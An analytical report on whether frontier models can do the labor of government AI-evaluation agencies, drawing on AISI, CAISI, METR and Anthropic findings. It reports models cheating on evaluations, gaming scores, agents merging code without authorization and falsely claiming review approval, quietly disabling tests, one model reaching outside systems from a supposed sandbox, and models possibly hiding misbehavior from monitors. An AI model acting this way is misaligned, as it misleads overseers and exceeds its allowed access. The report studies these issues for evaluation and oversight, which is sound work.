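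Their plan doesn't depend on cheap AI labor. If AI may change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, they reason, almost any public spending that improves the odds of a good outcome is worth the cost. Most of their measures would give officials information and authority, which AI labor can't supply. The optimistic argument strengthens the case for starting with those measures, because an agency can buy more AI labor at short notice, while a disclosure law takes longer to pass.

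In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create a new expert agency and to rework technology regulation more broadly. They use "regulatory debt" to mean the problems that build up when government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries. AI companies depend on personal data and cloud computing, and reach their users through search engines and app stores. Ramzanali and Lenhart say that the United States never dealt with the problems in those markets, and that the result was concentrated power and a great deal of secrecy. An agency with more labor, human or AI, would still be working under the same unsuitable laws.

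In Europe, the AI Office already has legal powers but may not have enough specialists to use them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares it with METR, which employs 30 people and focuses almost entirely on the risks from AI agents. The AI Office has to spread its staff over six units, some of which promote AI in robotics or for social purposes. One proposal cited in the paper would raise the AI safety unit to 100 full-time posts, about the size of UK AISI's technical staff, and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. The comparison with METR is also mildly encouraging for small agencies, since it suggests a few dozen people can do respected work if their task is narrow enough.

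### Keeping experts on call

LawAI accepts that government will not employ hundreds of AI specialists permanently and plans for emergencies instead. Its most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps of experts who already have security clearances. Like military reservists, they would train together, keep their ordinary jobs and serve for short periods when called. LawAI also recommends faster clearances, contracts that keep outside experts on retainer, and a new hiring route for people from private companies. It doubts that any of these measures except the reserve corps would be enough on its own.

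This resembles buying model labor, because the agency would pay mainly for the weeks when it needs help. Models would be faster to call up and wouldn't have another employer. LawAI warns that organizations may refuse to lend their experts in a crisis, when they need those experts most themselves. The problem would be acute if the crisis began at a frontier developer, since some of the people who best understood the model would work for the company under investigation.

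Reservists would bring recent experience from outside government and could help a small agency decide which of its models' findings to believe, but only during a call-up. Developers release models and publish risk reports all year, so at other times the agency's permanent staff would have to check its models' findings themselves.

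## Which analyses are limited by labor

According to premise 2, much of the analysis that matters is limited by labor. A working test is to imagine tripling an agency's qualified staff, while keeping its access to companies, computing budget, deadlines and legal authority the same, and ask how much more or better analysis it would produce. The work is limited by labor if output would nearly triple, and by something else if output would hardly change.

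Some analyses require a developer's permission, so extra labor alone can't make them possible. In March 2026 METR reported that one employee had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Two more people might have found a few others, but even a hundred could not have started without Anthropic's permission.

Most work lies between the extremes. Suppose an evaluation takes ten weeks: eight weeks of staff work that people can divide among themselves, and two weeks of machine time and waiting for answers. With three times the staff, the staff work takes less than three weeks and the whole evaluation a little under five, so the agency can complete about twice as many in a year. With unlimited labor, each evaluation would still take two weeks. In general, if labor makes up a share *s* of the time and the agency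 multiplies its labor by *n*, the work goes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*n*) times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

A task limited by labor today can therefore become limited by another input once labor is cheap. In the budget that the Institute for Progress drew up for the American center, computing is only 8 percent of the spending on staff and overhead, which is plausible for a center where people do the work. If models did most of the work, the center could run far more tests, and computing would soon become the limit.

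### One evaluation from start to finish

In a cyber evaluation of a new frontier model, AI agents try to break into simulated systems, but someone first has to decide that hacking is the threat to test, and which kind. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers six areas, from cyberattacks and biology to the emotional effects of chatbots. A larger staff could cover more areas, but it would not necessarily have the judgment, or the secret information sometimes needed, to tell which danger will matter most next year. IFP wants the American center to help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI projects. It also assigns few people to general tests of ability, on the grounds that industry already does those well.

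Writing the tasks is much more limited by labor. METR's original paper on time horizons used 170 tasks. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors explained that the team had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are very expensive to create. The team had also spent more than $150,000 on human baselines, in which skilled people attempt the tasks to establish how long they take. Tripling the number of tasks would meaningfully improve the analysis, but it would narrow the error bars by only about 40 percent, because they shrink roughly with the square root of the number of tasks.

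The cost of tasks also affects what evaluators measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgment that a program can score all its tasks, which makes them less open-ended than real work, and that very few heavily penalize a single mistake. Tasks that allow for mistakes are cheaper to baseline. Using such tasks probably makes the models look more capable than they are, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when METR scores their work as a whole instead of by algorithm. With more people, METR could write messier tasks and grade more of them by hand.

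Extra staff would help less with the baselines themselves. Human contractors finished most of METR's original tasks in eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that models had nearly outgrown even the expanded set. If the next tasks take a skilled person a week, each baseline will take at least a week, however large the staff. An agency must also decide who counts as skilled and how to treat failed attempts. METR (2026) estimates that different conventions could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

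The agents then need an environment to work in. UK AISI built its own simulated networks for cyber tests, and its open guide to evaluation engineering divides the supporting software into five layers, called Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale. Building these environments takes a lot of engineering labor, but an agency that starts now can reuse much of what exists. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, AISI's free testing framework, which CAISSI also uses. IFP expects that the American center's tests, once built, could run for many years before needing major updates. That seems right for the software but optimistic for the tasks, given how quickly METR's tasks became too easy for models.

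Someone also has to check that each task works. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber task that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. Solving every task by the intended route before giving it to a model is dull work, and three times as many staff could check about three times as many tasks.

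Elicitation uses labor, computing and access. Much of it is trying different scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and breaks a job into steps. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a programming test by almost 40 percent over the best model with a minimal scaffold, although the difference has since narrowed. More people can try more scaffolds, but each trial uses computing.

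Access matters because companies put filters on their models to block dangerous requests. UK AISI can have developers switch off their cyber filters for its tests. METR (2026) received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails for its evaluation, along with the model's unedited reasoning. An agency with only the public product would measure the filters as well as the model, and hiring more people wouldn't change that.

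Running the tests mostly takes computing and elapsed time. UK AISI usually gives each model ten attempts at each task. Good test design can reduce the computing and time needed, and the institute has released a tool that stops testing where an estimate is already precise and continues where it is uncertain. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing from them for its evaluations. The companies would not necessarily provide three times as much computing if METR tripled its staff.

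### From transcripts to conclusions

Reading transcripts is the step most limited by labor. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, an early study by UK AISI, agents based on nine models attempted 71 hacking tasks and produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. One person spending an hour on each would need about three and a half years to read them. The institute looked beyond pass rates and found that one agent refused the task in 10 percent of its attempts and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30 percent, neither of which shows that the model lacked the skill.

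The American center, CAISI, faced the same problem. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) says CAISI had tested too many models on too many benchmarks to read every transcript by hand. It used three AI models to score each transcript for cheating, while staff reviewed examples to improve the models' instructions. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* adds that spot checks may miss rare behavior.

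Reading three times as many logs can more than double the chance of noticing a rare problem. On a set of hacking challenges called Cybench, NIST reported that agents had found the answer online in at least 0.3 percent of logs. At that rate, reading 100 randomly chosen logs gives about a one in four chance of seeing at least one case. Reading 300 raises the chance to almost 60 percent, and reading 1,000 raises it to 95 percent.

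More reviewers might catch more of a model's cheating during an evaluation, but they couldn't determine how to score it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

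Statistics probably takes the least staff time, and a small agency can borrow much of what it needs. UK AISI publishes free tools, and NIST advises evaluators to choose an explicit statistical model before they interpret scores. The harder problem is a shortage of data. Understanding AI notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. A better statistician could describe that uncertainty more accurately, but METR would need more long tasks to reduce it.

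When the time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol proved unreliable, METR used other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. A year earlier, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist had made METR more confident that its results for GPT-5 were not misleading. In both cases, METR's interpretation depended on judgment and on information from OpenAI.

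METR also found the model's bad behavior somewhat reassuring, because it was overt and OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says a normal pre-release test cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Without that access, an agency could triple its staff and still be unable to tell whether a model had stopped misbehaving or had learned to hide it.

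The last step is the write-up. AI labor can speed up the drafting, but not the developer's review. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review was about confidentiality and did not change its conclusions.

### The rest of an agency's work

Checking a risk report against its evidence begins with careful reading, so extra readers help at first. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR noted that most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models. Anthropic had therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees to judge the models' abilities. A reader can see that this is weak evidence, but finding out whether the 16 were right requires talking to them or seeing how they work. For an earlier review, METR had an unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, written answers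 and interviews with key employees. A larger team could prepare better questions, but the employees would have no more time to answer them.

Reviewing incident logs is limited mainly by labor, provided the agency has the logs. After its own incident in July 2026, UK AISI reviewed all 122 runs over several days using automated scanning and expert reading. Companies have far more to search. Anthropic widened one search to about 481 million transcripts. At a minute each, one person would need more than 4,000 working years to read them, so only models can cover that much text, and tripling a human staff would make no practical difference.

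Tracking new models and papers passes the test most easily where the material is public. In the spring and summer of 2026, the American center assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models with downloadable weights, without needing an agreement with either developer. More staff could test more such models, sooner and in more ways. They could also track more papers, although IFP notes that companies keep much of what they know secret. IFP also says that public knowledge tends to circulate among experts without reaching officials. A few more people who write good briefings could help it reach them.

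Extra staff can sort public comments as fast as they arrive, but can't make people submit them sooner. CAISSI is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for measuring uplift, or how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. Drafting a standard also takes judgment about which objections to accept, and an earlier set of CAISSI guidelines went through at least two public drafts. A standard is of little use unless companies and other governments agree to follow it, and they decide on their own schedules.

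No agency has tripled its staff while everything else stayed the same, so the gains in the table are estimates based on these accounts.

| Work | Scarcest input today | Gain from three times the staff | Next limit once labor is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threat | Judgment, secret knowledge | Small | Unchanged |
| Writing tasks | Labor | Large | Elapsed time for human baselines |
| Building test environments | Labor | Large | Computing |
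| Elicitation | Labor, computing | Moderate | Computing, access to unfiltered models |
| Running the tests | Computing, elapsed time | Small | Unchanged |
| Reading transcripts | Labor | Large | Judgment on disputed cases |
| Statistics | Data from tasks and runs | Small | Unchanged |
| Interpretation | Judgment, access | Small | Unchanged |
| Write-up | Labor, elapsed time | Moderate | Company review |
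| Reading risk reports | Labor, access | Moderate | Access to internal evidence |
| Going through incident logs | Labor | Large | Access to complete logs |
| Tracking public models and papers | Labor | Large | Computing |
| Sorting public comments | Labor | Large | The comment period |
| Drafting standards | Elapsed time, judgment | Small | Agreement among those affected |

Premise 2 therefore holds for much of an agency's work, especially making tests and reading what models did in them. It is weakest for deciding what to test and what the results mean.

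### Backdoors, weapons, human trials and acceptable risk

Tests for hidden backdoors are hard to classify. A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. IFP calls building such tests an open research problem, and infers that an agency could add many more people before the extra ones stopped being useful. This suggests that the work is limited by labor, but even if the added researchers are useful, tripling their number may not triple the discoveries.

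A search that finds no backdoor trigger is also weak evidence that none exists, because the trigger could be any of an enormous number of phrases. More labor allows more attempts, but nobody knows how many are enough. Researchers can at least practice on planted cases. UK AISI has used an auditing game, in which one team hides a behavior and another looks for it, to compare ten ways of catching models that deliberately underperform. Access is less of an obstacle for backdoors in models with downloadable weights, and IFP kept its staffing estimate low partly because people outside government can do much of the work.

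Labor limits part of the work on tests that need classified weapons knowledge, but the rest is closed to most staff. Much of the work can be done without classified information. For example, UK AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in chemistry and as many in biology, and found that experts with doctorates or similar experience score 48 percent in chemistry and 38 percent in biology. But whether a correct answer would remove a real obstacle for someone building a weapon may depend on facts that only cleared people know. IFP expects the American center to develop these tests with the Department of Energy or the Department of Homeland Security. Using AI would not remove this restriction, because an agency could give a model classified material only on a system approved to hold it.

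Human trials need participants' time. UK AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. Staff can design such a trial, recruit for it and grade the plans, and models already help grade similar ones. But a model can't replace the participants, because the trial measures what real novices can do.

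METR's trials of how much AI speeds up software developers ran short of participants willing to do some of their work without AI, a shortage that a larger research staff would not have fixed. In a follow-up, some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up. METR now considers the method unreliable.

Someone with authority has to decide whether a benefit is worth its risk. Analysts can estimate how likely a harm is and who would suffer it, but more analysis cannot settle whether the risk is acceptable. Labor can still affect whether that person decides in time. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute had judged open internet access in its cyber tests acceptable for earlier models, and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A larger staff might have noticed that the old reasoning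 no longer applied, but someone would still have had to weigh the value of realistic tests against the danger to people outside them.

### Whether the routine work matters

A skeptic could accept all this and still object that the labor-bound steps matter least and are already done well enough without cheap labor. Perfect transcripts will not help if an agency tests for the wrong threat or a company withholds the model that matters, and they do not determine how much risk a minister should accept.

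Skipping routine work has hidden real errors, including at a public agency. When CAISI searched its old transcripts with its new tool, it found that cheating had inflated some scores. On its internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit specific known software flaws, at least 4.8 percent of logs contained a success that came from cheating. The agents had crashed the target server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the flaw, which nobody could have seen from the scores alone.

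CAISI also found a mistake of its own during the search. It had been running SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. The test's documentation didn't state a clear preference, and CAISI discovered the difference by reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted. The effect on its scores was probably small, because it found successful cheating in only a fraction of a percent of its own logs from the test. But such tests are used to compare models, and an agency that doesn't know its test conditions differ from other evaluators' may compare them incorrectly.

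A more serious case, at Anthropic, fits the argument less neatly. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber test runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. An AI agent carried out the search, which missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into other organizations' systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

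The evidence went unnoticed for about seven months, so the routine reading clearly mattered, but it is less clear that a shortage of labor caused the delay. Anthropic has far more staff and computing power than any agency, yet it began looking only after a competitor's disclosure. Even then, it found the missing batch by accident while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

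## How well models do the work of evaluators

Premise 3 is that models can do an agency's technical work to the standard the analysis needs. The best-known evidence is the growth of time horizons. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

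That comparison matters because much of an agency's labor-bound work, such as building and repairing test environments, is programming. If models program as well as skilled people, an agency can give them a good part of that work.

A small trial suggests how quickly models are becoming more helpful. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models. Everyone had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Since everyone had a model, the trial measures the gain from using a newer one, not the gain from having one at all. It was also a pilot with a single task, which was unusually easy to score because the result was the script's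 running time.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a 27-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 27 hours. The tasks are self-contained, and the people METR times know about as much of the background as a new hire would, so someone already familiar with the system would often be faster.

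A model that succeeds half the time is more useful when a program can check its answers. The agency can run the model five times and keep an attempt that passes. If the attempts are independent, at least one would pass 97 percent of the time. But if the task is to judge whether a company's safety argument is sound, the agency gets five reports, some of them wrong, and somebody has to work out which. That could take as long as doing the analysis by hand.

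Retrying also helps less than this arithmetic suggests, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even with a perfect checker and unlimited attempts, it would have solved only about two-thirds of them.

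The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if METR's human times contain a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

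The early part of the trend may also overstate how much models improved. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes, so a model's horizon could rise from two minutes to half an hour without the model improving much. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with task length, so the growth from an hour upward is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the scale.

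### How agents do on a company's own work

OpenAI has published estimates of how often its coding agents complete real research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These rates are far lower than a 27-hour time horizon would suggest.

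Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Evaluators do similar work of both types. Watching a long batch of tests for crashes and stalls resembles monitoring a training run, while building the system that runs the batch is closer to writing the code that runs finished models.

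The gap widens if the agents have to be more reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal data with estimates based on METR's chart, looking at the length of tasks that agents complete with 80 percent success. For the companies' real work, Naam puts that length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The chart-based estimates are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

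Naam's comparison probably understates how useful the agents are. A task that needed one correction from a person presumably counts as a failure, even if the agent saved that person most of an afternoon. Counting such tasks as failures still gives an agency the more relevant measure of independence, since its few experts would have to make the corrections. An agency's work is likely to resemble OpenAI's internal tasks more than METR's self-contained ones, because it too depends on earlier conversations, half-documented software and unwritten knowledge.

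### Tasks without an answer key

METR's November report also included a few tasks that only people could score. In one, METR asked models to do an evaluator's job by designing AI evaluations that METR could use in its research, and its staff scored the results. None was good enough to use, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Still, every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar".

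This is the most direct test so far of whether models can replace the people who design evaluations of other models, and for now they can't. METR's standard is high, and many evaluations that people propose would probably fail it too. An agency could still use the models' designs as rough drafts. But it would need someone who could recognize a bad design, and agencies have trouble hiring people with that expertise.

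Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Reviewing a risk report takes a similar skill, because the reviewer has to decide whether a conclusion follows from its premises when no program can settle the question, and whether the premises leave something out. The result is only suggestive, since a risk report also contains data and technical claims that a model may handle better.

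The same weakness had appeared earlier in the year. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. An agency that gave such a model a vague assignment might get a competent study of the wrong question. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

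Training methods explain much of this unevenness. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and works best when a program can check them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

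Nobody can yet say how soon models will catch up on such work. METR has too few judgment tasks to establish a trend, and Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that these tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore weak evidence of when a model will be able to design a good evaluation. Opus 5.5's rating suggests it could be soon, but it is a single rating.

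### Reading transcripts

Models already do much of the first reading of transcripts. In 2025, CAISI searched its old logs and found that some agents had cheated, either by getting the solution from somewhere they were not supposed to look or by exploiting a weakness in the automatic grader. People then confirmed each successful case that NIST reported.

Human confirmation removes false alarms but doesn't catch cheating the models missed, so the published rates are minimums. CAISI had no complete human review to compare with its tool's results, so the search doesn't show what share of the cheating models find.

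METR similarly divides the work between software and people. For each model it evaluates, METR runs every task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs. Language models and keyword searches flag possible cheating, staff look for more by hand, and several people then check the flagged runs before settling the scores. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but in practice the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the software breaks and tasks need fixing.

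In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR also had a model read the reasoning GPT-5 produced as it worked. The model found many cases of cheating, and METR used its review to help conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. Supporting that conclusion requires more of the reviewing model than finding cases of cheating, because the model must be able to recognize deliberate underperformance if it occurs.

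In a recent study, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to monitor about 1,600 transcripts of AI agents doing safety research. The monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4 percent. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tend to show up in its written reasoning, but it adds that this might not be true of future models.

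Checking that optimism by hand would take a lot of reading. If a person read 100 of the 1,561 transcripts the monitor had cleared and found no cheating in them, the true rate of cheating among the cleared transcripts could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. That would mean about 47 missed cases, more than the monitor had found.

### Running behavioral tests

Models can also hold the conversations that some safety tests require. Petri, an open-source tool, simulates conversations in which someone tries over several turns to get a model to misbehave. It is one of several automated tools that measure common problems such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A person would need hours to hold a few dozen of these conversations, so a small agency could test far more situations with such a tool.

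Anthropic uses Petri as the final test of its automated safety research, but describes such evaluations as only proxies for real-world misalignment. It also notes that some failures may be so rare or so new that no benchmark exists for them. An agency that relied on the standard tools would therefore be best at finding the problems developers already know to test for.

### Safety research by models

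Anthropic has also given models whole research projects. In one experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to let a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the stronger model achieved, from zero (no better than its weak teacher) to one (as good as if it had learned from correct answers).

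Two human researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising published methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five more days, after 800 hours of combined work. The experiment cost Anthropic about $18,000 in model use and training, or $22 per hour of agent work, not counting the people who set it up.

Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 110 hours, while the agents put in 800 and started from the human result. The agents worked out their own hypotheses and experiments from a deliberately vague starting direction, but a server scored their attempts, so they always had a score to improve.

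They also gamed the scoring in ways Anthropic had not anticipated. All the experiments used small, freely available models, and The Decoder reported that the gains disappeared in production. Anthropic concluded that automated research is already practical on problems whose outcomes can be graded, and that the bottleneck in safety research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. METR's staff found that the models' work on designing evaluations fell short.

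In a later, broader experiment, Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, one at a time. By Anthropic's measurements, Claude closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem. Its best methods also worked on benchmarks it had not seen during the research and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

To compare Claude with people, Anthropic gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours to devise their own methods. On deception, six of them closed 20 percent of the gap on average, while Claude averaged 85 percent. But Claude made more than 150 attempts in one of its deception runs, and the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing the results. Claude's best method also did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal, a much smaller difference than between the averages. Anthropic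 treats the results mainly as support for having Claude find promising methods that people then refine.

This time the approach also worked on a large commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying over 50 solutions on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic has not tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

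An agency doesn't train commercial models, but eliciting a model's abilities involves a similar loop of trying something and scoring the result. Models should be good at this, since every attempt gets a score. But they may also raise the score by cheating, in which case the agency would report an ability the tested model doesn't have.

### Errors that look like good work

Agents sometimes misreport what they have done. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes agents that added code to a project's main version without authorization and falsely claimed that review agents had approved it. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. At an agency, a model could falsely report that it had solved every task by the intended method or that a second model had checked its work, and staff would need the logs to find out.

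The harm from a gamed score depends on what the agency is measuring. In a test of dangerous abilities, an agent that cheats looks more capable than it is, and the agency may raise a false alarm. In a test of safeguards, a model that reports only its favorable results makes the safeguard look stronger than it is, and the agency may endorse a developer's mistaken claim. The second error is worse for the public. It is also harder to notice, because neither the agency nor the developer has an immediate reason to recheck the result.

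Models can also miss problems that nobody asked them to look for. A tool that scores logs for cheating would probably not have caught CAISI's mistake over internet access in its programming test, since an agent can avoid cheating even when the test is set up incorrectly. The agent that searched Anthropic's test runs for security incidents apparently did not report that a batch of transcripts was missing.

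Using more agents doesn't necessarily produce more ideas. When Claude worked on sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods it proposed trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. The lack of variety did little harm in Anthropic's experiment because the technique worked. It would be a bigger problem for an agency looking for an unknown danger, because a hundred agents might spend their time on the same few known possibilities.

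### What an agency could hand over now

The table separates work that models can take over today from work that still needs an expert's supervision. "Replaceable" means that a model can do most of the work, though someone still has to assign it and accept the result. There is little direct evidence either way for the last few rows.

| Work | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Programming with automatic checks | Models usually match or beat skilled people | Replaceable |
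| First reading of transcripts for a specified problem | Models find real cheating, but nobody knows how much they miss | Replaceable |
| Watching long test runs | Agents succeed at an estimated 79 percent of similar work at OpenAI | Replaceable for routine faults |
| Confirming cheating and settling scores | People still do this at CAISI and METR | Needs supervision |
| Elicitation | Models do well at research with a score, but sometimes game it | Needs supervision |
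| Behavioral tests for known problems | Tools such as Petri run them, but the results are only proxies | Needs supervision |
| Designing evaluations | METR found no design it would use | Needs supervision |
| Choosing which threats to test | Models made poor choices of priorities in one open-ended research task | Largely untested |
| Interpreting disputed results | Little direct evidence | Largely untested |
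| Finding what a risk report leaves out | Models do worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments | Largely untested |

An agency could test the last of these cheaply. It could collect risk reports and safety cases whose flaws human reviewers have already listed, such as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ask models what is wrong with each. It would then count how many known flaws the models found and have an expert judge whether any new ones were real. The models would have to predate the published reviews and work without internet access, or they might repeat the reviewers' answers.

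## What happened when public agencies gave analysis to models

Models do well on many tasks that researchers have prepared for them. Agency staff have to prepare the tasks themselves, separate good results from bad ones, and then act on the results, so some of the gain may be lost. Several public bodies have published accounts of using models this way. The account closest to the six-premise argument comes from UK AISI, whose engineers used frontier models to attack their own research platform.

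### UK AISI's search of its own platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes a two-week search for misconfigurations, settings that give someone access they should not have. The institute's engineering, security and cyber teams worked on a separate copy of the platform that held no real data. They assumed an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or steal their credentials.

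The models found several flaws that nobody had known about. One let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data without the victims doing anything. Exploiting it took five steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found this attack for under £150. All the model use in the project cost less than £1,000, which is less than two weeks' salary for one engineer.

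Of the three methods the teams tried, asking a coding agent to review the platform's source code for security flaws took the most staff time, though it had looked like the least work. It was easy to set up and produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" flaws. But many of the flaws were less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit in practice, and some were compromises the engineers had chosen deliberately. Only the most experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered, so the method saved little of their time, which was the hardest to replace.

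The other two methods took more preparation but gave clearer results. In one, an agent tried to break into the platform by itself. In the other, a security researcher directed the model and approved each action. Both led to the five-step attack. When an agent reaches forbidden data, it shows that the flaw is real, but someone still has to check a flaw reported from reading code. Reviewing a developer's risk report is more like reading code. A model could list fifty weaknesses in an afternoon, and an agency's best people might spend the next week discarding most of them.

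UK AISI also had advantages that it wouldn't have when studying a developer. It could see all the code, test every suspicion on a working system and ask the people who had built it. It didn't run a second team without models for comparison, so the exercise can't show how much labor the models saved. But the agency did get useful analysis that it probably wouldn't have had otherwise.

### Sorting public consultations

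The UK government has better measurements for a more routine job, working out what people said in public consultations. Officials or contractors have to do this for about 600 consultations a year, some of which draw more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, a government software team, built a tool called Consult that proposes a list of themes for each question. Officials edit the list, and language models then mark which themes appear in each response. An evaluator looking for known kinds of cheating in thousands of transcripts has a similar task.

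The best-known test was on a government-commissioned review of the water industry. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. This comparison unfairly favors Consult because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

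The 50,000 responses were also easier to analyze than they sound. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, counted 50,114 responses, and 96 percent came through campaigns by four organizations. Water companies, regulators and environmental groups sent long submissions that didn't follow the questionnaire, and policy experts read those one by one. A developer's risk report is much more like those long submissions than a campaign survey.

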